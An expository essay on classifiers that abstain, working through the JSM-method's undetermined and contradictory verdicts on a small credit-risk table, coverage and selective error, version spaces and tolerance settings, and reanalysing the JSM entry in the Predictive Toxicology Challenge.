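# Classifiers That Refuse to Decide: Undetermined and Contradictory Verdicts in Medicine and Finance

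## What it means for a classifier to refuse

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants into good and bad credit risks, or patients into those with and without a disease. Most classifiers return a class for every case, including cases they are likely to get wrong, but some can return no class. Researchers call this abstention, refusal or the reject option, and it has drawn interest in medicine and finance, where a wrong answer can harm a patient or cost a lender money.

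A small table of loan applicants shows why a program might need the option of refusing to decide. Kwuida and Ignatov (2021), in *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning*, use twelve applicants to illustrate one method of machine learning. Eight are training examples, which the program learns from because their correct class is already known. Four of these are marked plus, for a good credit risk, and four are marked minus. The remaining four applicants have not yet been classified.

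Applicant 10 is an older woman with higher education and an average salary. One past applicant who differed from her only in age was a good risk, and another who differed only in education was a bad risk. Each of her four attributes occurs among both the good risks and the bad ones. A program that had to answer yes or no would have to give one of these resemblances more weight, and eight examples provide little basis for choosing which. Its answer would be close to a guess, but the loan officer would see the same yes or no as for any other applicant.

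### Four verdicts

The method in this example looks for hypotheses, which are sets of attributes that examples of one class share and that no example of the other class has in full. Five hypotheses are enough to classify anyone added to the table. Two indicate a good risk: a high salary alone, and the combination of being a woman, middle-aged, with higher education and an average salary. Three indicate a bad risk: secondary education alone, being a man with a low salary, and being an older woman with specialised education and an average salary.

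The program then checks which hypotheses a new applicant meets. *Machine Learning on the Basis of Formal Concept Analysis* (Kuznetsov, 2001) sets out the four possible results. A case that meets at least one positive hypothesis and no negative one gets a positive verdict, and the reverse gives a negative verdict. If the case meets no hypotheses, it is not classified, and the verdict is undetermined. If it meets hypotheses of both kinds, the verdict is contradictory. Each of the four waiting applicants gets a different result.

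| Applicant | Attributes | Positive hypotheses met | Negative hypotheses met | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | woman, young, specialised education, high salary | high salary | none | positive |
| 10 | woman, old, higher education, average salary | none | none | undetermined |
| 11 | man, middle-aged, secondary education, low salary | none | secondary education; man with low salary | negative |
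| 12 | man, old, secondary education, high salary | high salary | secondary education | contradictory |

Kwuida and Ignatov call applicant 12 "undetermined", although his verdict is contradictory under the rule they state just before. The slip is easy to make because the same literature also calls every case awaiting classification an "undetermined example", whatever verdict it later receives.

The program assigns no class to applicants 10 and 12, but for different reasons. It has too little evidence about her, so no hypothesis applies. It has enough evidence about him to support two verdicts, which contradict each other. If the lender found the record of an earlier borrower with exactly her attributes, the program would gain a hypothesis that covers her, whether or not that borrower repaid. If the earlier borrower had exactly his attributes instead, the program would lose a hypothesis. A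 bad outcome would refute the hypothesis that a high salary is enough to make someone a good risk, and a good outcome would refute the hypothesis that secondary education is enough to make someone a bad one.

The two verdicts call for different next steps. A doctor who gets an undetermined verdict on a patient looks for something new, such as another test or a condition absent from the training examples. If the verdict is contradictory, the doctor can re-examine particular findings already in the file, since one of them may be mistaken or may count for less than the program assumes.

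Kwuida and Ignatov calculate how much each attribute contributes to a verdict using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. For applicant 10, every attribute scores zero. For applicant 12, the high salary scores +1 and the secondary education −1. Both applicants total zero, so anyone who saw only the totals could not tell the undetermined verdict from the contradictory one.

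Statistical classifiers have a similar problem, because many of them use a single confidence score to decide when to refuse. *CHASE* (2026) points out that such a score does not by itself show whether the doubt comes from ordinary prediction error, data unlike the training data, or insufficient evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines language models that judge whether a body of evidence supports a claim, and it makes "conflicting" a separate verdict. Such a model can be confident of an answer even when the evidence on a crucial point conflicts, and a rule that refuses only when confidence is low would accept that answer.

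### Wrong answers and missing answers

When a classifier returns a class, it can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a positive verdict on a negative case, and a false negative is a negative verdict on a positive case. The practical meaning of these errors depends on which class is called "positive". In the credit table, the positive class is the good risk, so a false positive is a loan to someone who will not repay, and a false negative is a sound borrower whom the lender turns away. In a test for a disease, the positive class is usually the illness, so a false positive alarms a healthy person and may lead to needless treatment, while a false negative leaves a sick person untreated.

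A refusal is neither right nor wrong, so an ordinary error rate does not account for it. Researchers therefore report both coverage, which is the share of all cases that the classifier decides, and selective error, which is the error rate among the decided cases. Suppose a classifier decides 80 of 100 loan applications and gets 4 of those decisions wrong. Its coverage is 80%, and its selective error is 4 out of 80, or 5%.

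The general definitions, as *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives them, treat the classifier as a pair of functions. One function, f, picks a class for a case x. The other, s, equals 1 if the classifier is to answer and 0 if it is to refuse. For a randomly drawn case X whose true class is Y:

- coverage = P[s(X) = 1]
- selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | s(X) = 1]

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. If every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and every right answer a loss of 0, selective risk equals selective error. A lender could instead give a bad loan a larger loss than a missed good customer, so that bad loans raise the selective risk more. The 5% in the example counts both kinds of error equally, so it would be the same whether all four mistakes were unpaid loans or missed good customers.

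The 5% is also not enough to judge whether the refusals were worth making, which depends on how the classifier would have done on the 20 applicants without a verdict. If it would have got 6 of them wrong, it would have made 10 errors in 100 cases, and refusing cut its error rate from 10% to 5%. If it would have got only 1 wrong, its error rate without refusals would also have been 5%. The refusals then removed no more errors than leaving out 20 applicants at random would be expected to, and 20 people are still waiting for a decision. A classifier can also lower its selective error by deciding very few cases. One that answers only one case in a hundred, and gets it right, has a selective error of zero, so selective error means little unless coverage is reported with it.

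### The claim about medicine and finance

Kwuida and Ignatov raise the subject in one sentence of their paper, the notes of an invited talk mainly about explaining what a classifier has done. In reviewing related work, they observe that the method can leave a new case unclassified or label it contradictory, and they remark that this "might be an especially important property" in fields such as medicine and finance, where wrong decisions can have regrettable results. They do not test this claim in the paper.

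Kwuida and Ignatov's experiments could not have tested whether refusing to classify prevents harmful mistakes. Their credit table is an illustration with no recorded outcomes for the four new applicants, so nobody can check whether refusing applicants 10 and 12 prevented a mistake. The classification method's only trial on real data used a standard set of 101 animals. They trained the program on 99 of them to tell birds from other animals, then had it classify the remaining two, a chicken and a worm. It classified both correctly without refusing either, and a mistake would have done no harm.

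An earlier paper, *Interpretable Concept-Based Classification with Shapley Values* (Ignatov and Kwuida, 2020), also mentions medicine and finance in its abstract, but its point is that errors there can have serious consequences, so experts should see how much each attribute contributed to a classification. Such an explanation can help a doctor or loan officer catch a bad verdict, but the classifier still gives one.

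The remark is still plausible, and others make the argument at more length. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) name medical diagnosis as an area where wrong predictions can have serious consequences and where a program could pass doubtful cases to a human expert. They expect the program to make fewer errors on the remaining cases, to earn more trust from users, and still to save time if people rarely have to step in. *Learning with Rejection* says that a wrong diagnosis can be very expensive, while abstaining may cost no more than some further tests.

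These arguments hold only if the classifier would often have got the refused cases wrong, whoever takes them over does better, and avoiding those errors is worth the extra work and delay. The conditions can fail even where errors are serious. A hospital may have no specialist free to look at the refused cases, and delay, like a wrong diagnosis, can harm a patient. Whether refusal helps in medicine or finance therefore has to be measured in each field, and sometimes in each clinic.

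### Two lines of work

The statistical study of refusal began with machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow treated reading characters corrupted by worn printing or device noise as a problem of decision under uncertainty. The designer either weights each consequence of the machine's decisions and finds the rule with the lowest expected loss, or fixes the share of characters the machine may leave unread and finds the rule with the lowest error rate at that share. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for refusing, under which the machine refuses when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, and relates the probability of error to the probability of refusal.

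Later work in this line separated two reasons for refusing. Hendrickx and colleagues use "ambiguity rejection" when the model cannot recover the right relation between a case's features and its class, for example because the classes overlap, and "novelty rejection" when the case is too unlike the training examples. These loosely resemble the contradictory and undetermined verdicts, respectively, but an undetermined case need not be novel. All of Applicant 10's attributes occur in the training examples, and two past applicants differ from her in a single respect. She is undetermined because her combination of attributes satisfies no hypothesis.

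The other line comes from logic. In the late 1970s Viktor Finn, working in Moscow, proposed the JSM-method, named after the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill had argued that if several instances of a phenomenon have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is its cause or its effect. Finn wanted to give such reasoning from examples a strict deductive form that a computer could carry out. *Plausible inferences and plausible reasoning* (Finn, 1988) describes the method in detail. Kuznetsov restates it in terms of formal concept analysis, the mathematics of tables of objects and attributes, and Kwuida and Ignatov use that version. One application Kuznetsov mentions is drug research, where the attributes can be fragments of a molecule and the class a biological property of the compound.

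Under Chow's rule, a classifier should refuse more often when errors are more harmful relative to refusals. The basic JSM rule doesn't consider these harms, so Applicant 10 would remain undetermined whether she asked for a hundred dollars or a million. This fits poorly with the claim about medicine and finance, which relies on the JSM method but singles out those fields only because mistakes in them are so harmful.

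The word "reject", which the field also inherited from the reading machines, causes confusion in lending. *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992) compared systems for reading handwritten digits by how their error rates changed with their rejection rates. A rejected digit in such a comparison counts as neither correct nor incorrect, because the machine has not read it. A bank that rejects an applicant, however, has decided against them. In the credit table, the bank would reject applicant 11 on the classifier's advice, while the classifier rejects applicants 10 and 12 in the technical sense, which formally leaves their applications open. If the lender's software treats a missing answer as a no, all three receive the same rejection letter.

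## How rules learned from examples leave cases undetermined or contradictory

The JSM-method derives the five credit hypotheses from eight past applicants. It finds attributes that applicants in the same class share, then checks whether anyone in the other class also has them.

| Applicant | Gender | Age | Education | Salary | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | young | higher | high | good |
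| 2 | woman | middle-aged | specialised | high | good |
| 3 | woman | middle-aged | higher | average | good |
| 4 | man | old | higher | high | good |
| 5 | man | young | higher | low | bad |
| 6 | woman | middle-aged | secondary | average | bad |
| 7 | woman | old | specialised | average | bad |
| 8 | man | old | secondary | low | bad |

The method needs attributes that an applicant either has or lacks, so each column must first be split into attributes of this kind, a step called scaling. Age becomes three attributes (young, middle-aged and old), and the scaled table has eleven in total.

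### From shared attributes to hypotheses

Let G be the set of applicants and M the set of attributes. Two "derivation operators", both written with a prime, lead from one to the other. For a group of applicants A and a set of attributes B, Kwuida and Ignatov define them as follows:

- A′ = {m ∈ M : every applicant in A has m}
- B′ = {g ∈ G : g has every attribute in B}

Applicants 1 and 2 have only a high salary in common, so {1, 2}′ = {high salary}. The good risks with a high salary are 1, 2 and 4, so {high salary}′ = {1, 2, 4}. These three also share only the high salary, so {high salary}″ = {high salary}. A set of attributes B is called an intent if B″ = B, which means it lists everything that some group of applicants has in common. Among the bad risks, {low salary} is not an intent. The two bad risks with low salaries, 5 and 8, are both men, so {low salary}″ = {man, low salary}.

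The method computes the intents of the good risks and of the bad risks separately. A positive hypothesis is then a non-empty set of attributes H that meets two conditions:

- H is an intent of the positive examples.
- H ⊄ g′ for every negative example g, meaning that no negative example has all of H.

Negative hypotheses are defined the same way, with the classes exchanged. An intent that fails the second condition is called "falsified", and one counterexample is enough to falsify it. Ignatov's *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) gives the example of higher education, which three of the four good risks have, but so does applicant 5, a bad risk.

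The eight applicants yield sixteen non-empty intents, eight for each class.

| Shared attributes | Shared by | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| high salary | 1, 2, 4 (good) | none | minimal hypothesis |
| higher education | 1, 3, 4 (good) | 5 | falsified |
| woman, middle-aged | 2, 3 (good) | 6 | falsified |
| man, higher education, high salary | 1, 4 (good) | none | hypothesis, not minimal |
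| all four attributes of applicant 3 | 3 (good) | none | minimal hypothesis |
| all four attributes of 1, 2 or 4 | one applicant each (good) | none | hypotheses, not minimal |
| secondary education | 6, 8 (bad) | none | minimal hypothesis |
| man, low salary | 5, 8 (bad) | none | minimal hypothesis |
| old | 7, 8 (bad) | 4 | falsified |
| woman, average salary | 6, 7 (bad) | 3 | falsified |
| all four attributes of applicant 7 | 7 (bad) | none | minimal hypothesis |
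| all four attributes of 5, 6 or 8 | one applicant each (bad) | none | hypotheses, not minimal |

A hypothesis is minimal if it contains no smaller hypothesis of the same class. "Man, higher education, high salary" is not minimal because it contains the hypothesis "high salary". Anyone who meets the longer hypothesis also meets the shorter one, so the program can drop the longer one without changing any verdict. That leaves the five minimal hypotheses in the table, two positive and three negative.

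These five give applicants 9 to 12 the verdicts positive, undetermined, negative and contradictory, respectively. Applicant 10 is one attribute short of matching a hypothesis on each side. Those two hypotheses are the full descriptions of applicants 3 and 7.

Some authors merge the undetermined and contradictory verdicts. *A Meta-Learning Algorithm for Interrogative Agendas* (2023) calls a case undetermined if it meets hypotheses of both kinds or of neither, and suggests majority voting as an alternative. Voting would not decide either case here, because applicant 12 meets one hypothesis on each side, which is a tie, and applicant 10 meets none.

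An undetermined verdict also depends on a complete search, because it means that no hypothesis applies. The simplest procedure checks every subset of a case's attributes. An applicant with four attributes has only sixteen subsets, but each added attribute doubles the number, and a hospital record with fifty attributes has about a quadrillion. Better algorithms exist, but Kuznetsov shows that deciding whether any hypothesis supports a given classification is NP-complete in general, so no known method does it quickly for every large table. If a program stops early, it can miss a hypothesis and may then report a case as undetermined when it has a verdict, or as positive when it is contradictory.

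### How much depends on a single example

Ignatov's tutorial has an earlier version of the credit table, with the same applicants 1 to 7 but without applicant 8. Without him, applicant 6 is the only bad risk with secondary education and applicant 5 the only one with a low salary, so neither attribute links two bad risks. The only negative hypotheses are then the complete descriptions of applicants 5, 6 and 7. On those seven examples, applicant 11 would be undetermined and applicant 12 would get a positive verdict because of his salary. Adding applicant 8 makes the verdict on applicant 11 negative and the verdict on applicant 12 contradictory.

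A wrong label can matter as much as a missing example. If applicant 5 had repaid but a clerk had recorded it wrongly, the correct table would contain no counterexample to higher education. Higher education would then become a positive hypothesis, and applicant 10 would be classified as a good risk.

The original JSM-method requires at least two examples to share a hypothesis's attributes, which guards against hypotheses with too little support. Kuznetsov drops this condition as inessential, to keep the mathematics uniform. If the lender restores it, it eliminates two of the five minimal hypotheses, those that describe applicants 3 and 7 in full. None of the four verdicts changes, because each eliminated hypothesis uses all four attributes and could only classify an applicant identical to the one it came from.

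The loss does appear when the program classifies its own examples. The method's "principle of sufficient ground" requires hypotheses with two or more supporting examples to correctly classify the examples they came from. In the credit table, the three remaining hypotheses classify six of the eight applicants correctly but leave applicants 3 and 7 without a verdict. By the method's own standard, the eight examples do not justify using the hypotheses at all, and the lender should collect more. Kwuida and Ignatov do not apply this test, and their illustration hardly needs it. It would be a sensible first check for a lender or a clinic because it needs no new data.

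Users of the method can also add its verdicts to the training examples and rerun it until nothing changes, which according to Kuznetsov takes few steps in practice. In the credit table it takes one, because adding applicant 9 as a good risk and applicant 11 as a bad one produces no new minimal hypothesis, and applicants 10 and 12 are classified as before. This procedure is dangerous in medicine and finance because a mistaken verdict becomes a training example that nobody has checked.

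### Exceptions to a falsified rule

One counterexample removes an intent completely, however many examples support it. A generalized form of the JSM-method keeps the intent and attaches exceptions, called hindrances. Kuznetsov defines the hindrances of a positive intent h as the smallest sets among

(h ∪ {m})⁻⁻, for each attribute m outside h,

where the two minus signs stand for the round trip through the negative examples. In words, the program adds one more attribute to h, finds the negative examples that have all of the result, and takes everything those examples share. The generalized hypothesis supports a positive verdict if the case has all of h but does not have all of any hindrance.

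The only counterexample to higher education as a sign of a good risk is applicant 5, a young man with a low salary. Adding "man", "young" or "low salary" to higher education matches only him among the bad risks, so the shared attributes are his whole description. No bad risk combines higher education with any other attribute. The generalized hypothesis is therefore that higher education makes someone a good risk, except for young men with low salaries.

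The other three falsified intents are restored in the same way, each with one past applicant as its exception. Applicant 10's higher education now supports a positive verdict, while her age, and the combination of being a woman and having an average salary, support a negative one. None of the exceptions applies to her, so her verdict changes from undetermined to contradictory.

Applicant 12 remains contradictory, and no hindrance could have changed that. An ordinary hypothesis has no counterexamples, so it has no exceptions that could apply to a case. If two ordinary hypotheses conflict over a case, they will still conflict after the program adds generalized hypotheses.

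Hindrances resolve a different conflict, between a hypothesis and a later example. Suppose the lender gives applicant 12 the loan and he defaults. Under the ordinary method, his default falsifies the hypothesis about high salaries, and applicant 9 loses the only ground for her positive verdict. With hindrances, a high salary still indicates a good risk except in an old man with secondary education. Applicant 9 keeps her positive verdict, and the next applicant with exactly applicant 12's attributes gets a negative one. The exception covers only applicants with all of those attributes, so a middle-aged man who otherwise matched applicant 12 would still get a contradictory verdict.

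### Shorter rules and more contradictions

The hypothesis about men with low salaries includes an unnecessary condition. No good risk in the table has a low salary, so "low salary" alone would separate the classes. The JSM-method keeps "man" because it records everything the examples share, and both bad risks with low salaries were men. Kuznetsov acknowledges that shorter conditions can be sufficient but prefers the longer ones because they describe the class in more detail.

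Data mining researchers often choose the shorter rules. A jumping emerging pattern is a set of attributes that occurs in at least one example of one class and in none of the other. The name refers to the jump in its frequency from zero in one class to above zero in the other. Every JSM hypothesis is such a pattern, but a pattern need not be an intent, so it can leave out attributes that its examples share.

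The credit table has six minimal patterns for good risks: high salary; middle age with specialised education; and higher education with any one of female sex, middle age, old age or average salary. It also has six for bad risks: secondary education; low salary; old age with any one of female sex, specialised education or average salary; and specialised education with average salary.

If the program applies the four-way rule to these patterns, applicants 9, 11 and 12 keep their verdicts. Applicant 10 changes from undetermined to contradictory, since she meets three of the positive patterns and two of the negative ones. The effect is larger over all 54 possible combinations of gender, age, education and salary:

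| Rules used | Positive | Negative | Undetermined | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSM hypotheses | 13 | 19 | 16 | 6 |
| Jumping emerging patterns | 13 | 21 | 0 | 20 |

The program refuses 20 times with the patterns and 22 times with the hypotheses, but with the patterns every refusal is a contradiction. So the kind of refusal depends on how much detail the rules must contain as well as on the evidence about the applicant. This weakens the advice to look for new evidence after an undetermined verdict and to re-examine the file after a contradictory one. Applicant 10's file, for example, is the same under both sets of rules. A doctor or loan officer needs to know which kind of rule the program uses before relying much on the reason it gives for refusing.

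### When agreement guarantees a correct answer

Neither kind of rule guarantees that the verdicts it gives are correct. An older approach, the version space, can guarantee this under certain conditions. Tom Mitchell, who introduced it, proposed keeping every rule that fits the examples instead of choosing one. A rule is consistent if it matches every positive example and no negative one, and the version space is the set of all consistent rules that the chosen language can express. A cautious program then assigns a class to a case only if all of these rules give that class. *Hypotheses and Version Spaces* (Ganter and Kuznetsov, 2003) compares this approach with the JSM-method and also describes a looser version, in which a chosen share of the rules is enough.

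Kuznetsov's example, which uses winter tyre chains from a 1999 motoring magazine, shows the difference. Four chains are expensive, which is the positive class, and three are cheap. The expensive chains all fit both front and rear wheels and are convenient and durable. The cheap ones are all rope chains that fit only the front wheels, and one is also convenient and durable. If a rule must be a single combination of attributes, it can use only those the expensive chains share, and it must include fitting the rear wheels to exclude the cheap ones. Four rules qualify: fitting both pairs of wheels, alone or together with convenience, durability or both.

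A rope chain that fits both pairs of wheels and is convenient and durable matches all four rules, so the version space classifies it as expensive, as does the JSM-method. A chain that fits both pairs and is convenient but not durable matches only two of the four, so the program refuses to classify it. The methods differ on a quick-mounting chain for front wheels only. A version space counts a case that matches no positive rule as negative, and this chain matches none of the four, so it is classified as cheap. The JSM-method learns each class from that class's own examples, so it needs evidence for a negative verdict too. It leaves the chain undetermined because the cheap examples were all rope chains and the chain therefore matches no negative hypothesis either.

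If all the rules in the version space agree on a new case, their answer is correct, provided that the language can express the true rule and every training label is correct. Under these conditions, the true rule matches every positive example and no negative one, so it belongs to the version space and gives the same answer as the others.

Both suppositions are demanding. Lecture slides from the University of Auckland call the same two conditions a "Big If" for a simpler learning procedure. The credit table does not meet both. Ganter and Kuznetsov prove that a version space of single combinations is empty unless there is exactly one minimal positive hypothesis, and the credit table has two. No single combination can match all four good risks because they have no attribute in common. Either a label is wrong or there is more than one way to be a good risk. The second is surely true of borrowers,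 and of patients with most diseases.

The lender could allow a richer language, with rules of the form "this combination or that one". If rules can join any number of combinations, the language can express every division of the 54 possible applicants into good and bad, so it is certain to include the true rule. But only eight of the 54 combinations occur in the training table, and the rules consistent with it divide the other 46 in every possible way. Exactly half of these rules classify any given new combination as good and half as bad, so requiring unanimity prevents errors on new applicants only because it leaves all of them unclassified.

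The JSM-method takes a middle course. Ganter and Kuznetsov show that its positive hypotheses can be found by building a separate version space for every group of positive examples and keeping the most specific rule from each. The good risks therefore don't all need to be good for the same reason. Applicants 1, 2 and 4 supply one reason, and applicant 3 supplies another. When all the positive examples do fit one combination, as with the tyre chains, every positive JSM verdict is also unanimous in the version space and has the same guarantee under the same conditions.

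In the credit table it has no such guarantee, even if every label is correct. Under one rule that fits all eight examples, a high salary makes someone a good risk only together with higher education or middle age, and anyone exactly like applicant 3 is also a good risk. This rule makes applicant 9, who is young and has specialised education, a bad risk. The JSM-method gives her a positive verdict without considering this rule, because it draws its hypotheses about bad risks from what the bad risks share, and none of those hypotheses applies to her. Her verdict is evidence in her favour, but other rules that fit the data just as well would reject her.

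Labels in real data can also be misleading, as when a sound borrower defaults after an accident or a hospital record contains the wrong diagnosis. In a version space, one such label can eliminate the true rule. The remaining rules may then agree on a wrong answer, or no rules may remain. *Generalizing Version Spaces* calls the requirement that rules strictly fit the data a fundamental limitation of the approach. The JSM-method's ban on counterexamples has the same weakness, although some versions of the method relax the ban.

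### Incomplete and over-abstract descriptions

So far the program has had a complete description of every new case. In real applications some information is missing, as when a patient arrives before their test results. *Logical settings for concept learning from incomplete examples in First Order Logic*, by Bouthinon, Soldano and Ventos, analyses this situation. Their work began with a problem in molecular biology, in which a known RNA sequence could fold into many structures and nobody knew which was the real one.

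They suppose that the program has already settled on one rule, and ask which answers about a new case are consistent with it. They call the case uncertain if both "positive" and "negative" are consistent with the rule, and contradictory if neither is. These categories differ from the JSM verdicts. In the JSM-method, a contradictory case fits hypotheses for both answers, while in theirs neither answer is consistent with the rule. Their uncertain case is one that a single rule could still place in either class.

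Whether a case is uncertain or contradictory in their sense depends on why something is missing from its description. In one of their examples, a program learning which birds fly has the rule that red birds do. Suppose it has to classify a migratory bird whose colour nobody recorded. The bird could be red, which would make it a flier, or green, which would not. Both answers are possible, so the case is uncertain, and someone can settle it by looking at the bird.

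Now suppose the person describing the bird left out its colour deliberately, believing that colour makes no difference in migratory birds. This stronger statement covers red and green migratory birds alike and implies that they all belong in the same class. "Positive" is consistent only if the rule classifies all of them as fliers, and "negative" only if it classifies none of them as fliers. The rule about red birds does neither, so the case is contradictory. Looking at the bird would not resolve this, because the conflict is over whether colour matters. Either the description is too abstract or the rule is wrong, and Bouthinon and colleagues treat such a result as a reason to reject the rule.

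A loan application could lack a salary for two reasons. If the applicant forgot to enter it, the lender can ask for it. If the lender removed the question as irrelevant, but the program's rule depends on salary, every applicant may get a contradictory verdict until someone changes the form or the rule.

The basic JSM-method cannot make this distinction because its table records only whether an applicant has an attribute, so a blank looks the same as a no. If applicant 12 had left his salary blank, the program would have missed the high salary that counts in his favour, found only his secondary education, and returned a negative verdict with no sign of a conflict. Trying each possible salary would expose the problem, because an average or low salary gives a negative verdict and a high one gives a contradictory verdict. The lender would then know to ask for a payslip before turning him down.

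## How strict the rule is, and how many cases it leaves undecided

The strict JSM-method, which allows no counterexamples, leaves 22 of the 54 possible applicants in the credit table undecided. A lender who finds this too many can change how many past examples must support a hypothesis, how many counterexamples a hypothesis may have, and what the program does when hypotheses conflict. Those choices divide the 54 applicants as follows.

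| Setting | Positive | Negative | Undetermined | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterexamples, at least one supporting example | 13 | 19 | 16 | 6 |
| No counterexamples, at least two supporting examples | 12 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| No counterexamples, at least three supporting examples | 18 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| One counterexample allowed | 13 | 17 | 3 | 21 |
| One counterexample allowed, conflicts put to a majority vote | 17 | 22 | 3 | 12 (ties) |

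### Supporting examples and counterexamples

If each hypothesis needs at least three supporting examples, only a high salary remains, because no negative hypothesis has more than two. The program then cannot give anyone a negative verdict. Applicant 12 becomes a good risk and gets the loan because his secondary education no longer counts against his high salary, even though the requirement was meant to make the program more cautious. The same problem can arise with real loan files and hospital records, because defaulters and sick patients are often much rarer than the rest, and a fixed minimum is harder to meet in the smaller class. Setting the minimum as a share of each class would reduce the problem.

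The other setting is a tolerance for counterexamples, written α. Masyutin, Kashnitsky and Kuznetsov, in *Lazy Classification with Interval Pattern Structures*, accept a positive hypothesis h if

|h′ ∩ G₋| / |G₋| ≤ α

Here G₋ is the set of negative examples, and the fraction is the share of them that have all of h and so contradict it. Negative hypotheses must pass the same test against the positive examples. If α is zero, the formula reduces to the ban on counterexamples.

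The credit table has four examples in each class, so one counterexample is 25% of a class and any tolerance below that has no effect. At 25%, all four falsified intents become hypotheses again. Most undetermined applicants then meet some hypothesis, but many meet hypotheses for both classes, and total refusals rise from 22 to 24. Tolerance reduces refusals here only when combined with a vote, which brings them down to 15.

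A low α can also be less strict than it looks, because it measures counterexamples as a share of the whole opposite class, not of the cases the hypothesis matches. Suppose a hypothesis about bad borrowers matches 1% of them and 0.3% of good borrowers. In a training file with 1,000 of each, it matches ten bad borrowers and three good ones, so a match seems a fair warning sign. Among 10,000 ordinary applicants, of whom 500 will default, it would match five who default and nearly thirty who repay.

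### Replacing the contradictory verdict

Many researchers using these methods treat a refusal to classify as a problem to solve. In *Graphlet-based lazy associative graph classification*, Kashnitsky and Kuznetsov (2015) state the four-way rule and immediately add that contradictory and undetermined cases call for probabilistic techniques with some tolerance. They also suggest counting the rules on each side and choosing the side with more.

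Another of their methods gives every case a verdict. In *Interval Pattern Concept Lattice as a Classifier Ensemble*, Kashnitsky and Kuznetsov first discard rules with too few supporting examples and rank the rest by how well they separate the classes. For each new case, the program takes the ten highest-ranked rules that match it and calculates the share of positives among the examples matching each rule. It labels the case positive if the average of these shares is at least the share of positives in the whole training set, and negative otherwise. The verdict can be the same whether the ten rules agree or split evenly.

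Buzmakov, Kuznetsov and Napoli, in *A New Approach to Classification by Means of Jumping Emerging Patterns*, describe a program that settles conflicts by placing the new case in each class in turn and relearning its patterns each time. If one placement leaves an example that no pattern accounts for, the program chooses the other class. If the patterns account for every example under both placements, it chooses the class that needs fewer patterns, on the principle that the simpler explanation is better.

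For applicant 12 in the credit table, both placements account for every example. Five patterns are enough if he is a good risk, and six are needed if he is a bad one, so he becomes a good risk. Applicant 10 needs five either way and stays unclassified. The other methods treat the same two people differently:

| Method | Applicant 10 | Applicant 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict hypotheses | undetermined | contradictory |
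| Vote among strict hypotheses | no verdict (0 to 0) | no verdict (1 to 1) |
| Vote among jumping emerging patterns | good risk (3 to 2) | no verdict (1 to 1) |
| Tolerance of 25%, then a vote | bad risk (1 to 2) | bad risk (1 to 2) |
| Fewest patterns | no verdict (5 each) | good risk (5 against 6) |

With the same eight training examples, each applicant is a good risk under one method and a bad risk under another. The additional verdicts therefore depend on the designer's choice of method as much as on the lender's records. A lender who wants fewer undecided cases could at least run two of these methods and leave undecided any applicant on whom they disagree.

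### The toxicology challenge

The largest public trial of the JSM-method was the Predictive Toxicology Challenge of 2000–2001. Its organisers asked research groups to predict from chemical structure alone whether a compound causes cancer in male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice. The groups trained their programs on roughly 500 compounds from the US National Toxicology Program and tested them on 185 compounds from the Food and Drug Administration, whose results the groups did not know. Fourteen groups submitted 111 models.

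Blinova, Dobrynin, Finn, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2003) describe the JSM entry in *Toxicology analysis by means of the JSM-method*. They used each molecule's fragments as its attributes and made no prediction for a compound with contradictory evidence. In their own summary, the method made "few predictions" and almost no errors.

How good that result is depends on how the challenge treated missing predictions. *Statistical evaluation of the Predictive Toxicology Challenge 2000–2001* (Toivonen, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2003) scored each model by two rates: the share of carcinogens it flagged and the share of harmless compounds it flagged by mistake. Both rates excluded compounds the model left unclassified, so a model could decline to classify a difficult carcinogen without lowering its score. The only penalty was indirect, since a result based on fewer compounds has to be stronger to be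 statistically significant.

The JSM entry had the most significant result of all 111 models on female mice, and one of the ten most significant on each of two other groups. For all three groups, the published rates are enough to calculate how many compounds they were based on.

| Animals | Compounds decided | Carcinogens flagged | Carcinogens called harmless | False alarms | Selective error | Error if all decided compounds were called harmless |
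|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female mice | 105 of 185 | 6 | 15 | 3 | 17% | 20% |
| Male mice | 111 of 185 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 12% | 13% |
| Female rats | 86 of 185 | 4 | 13 | 7 | 23% | 20% |

"Almost no errors" is true only of false alarms on mice. Even there, three of the nine compounds flagged for female mice were harmless, so the flags were not very reliable. When the entry reached a verdict on a carcinogen, it usually classified it as harmless, which is the more dangerous mistake if anyone relies on the answer. Calling every decided compound harmless would have produced only slightly more errors on mice, and fewer on female rats.

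The entry also doesn't seem to have left carcinogens undecided more often than other compounds. Of the 80 compounds it left undecided for female mice, 14 (18%) were carcinogens, compared with 20% of those it decided. It flagged six of the 35 carcinogens in that test set.

The entry did learn something about which compounds cause cancer in female mice. Two thirds of the compounds it flagged were carcinogens, compared with a fifth of those it decided, and the probability of random flagging doing as well is about 0.002. But with 111 models in the competition, some were bound to look good by luck. Toivonen and colleagues calculate that fully correcting for this would raise the probability to about 0.2. They consider that figure far too cautious because the models were not independent, but they also found that the 111 models taken together did about as well as random guesses.

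In the self-check described earlier, Blinova and colleagues' hypotheses correctly classified only 42% of the training examples they came from. If none of the hypotheses had a counterexample, no example could have matched a hypothesis of the wrong class, so the other 58% must have received no verdict. By the method's own standard, the group needed more compounds, or better descriptions of them, before predicting anything.

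Most of the test compounds were pharmaceuticals, while the training set also had industrial chemicals and pollutants, and all but 23 test compounds had at least one fragment missing from the training set. But Toivonen and colleagues found no correlation between the number of unfamiliar fragments in a compound and how often the models classified it correctly. This suggests that unfamiliarity does not explain the models' errors, and a program that refused the most unfamiliar compounds would probably have discarded about the same share of right answers as of wrong ones.

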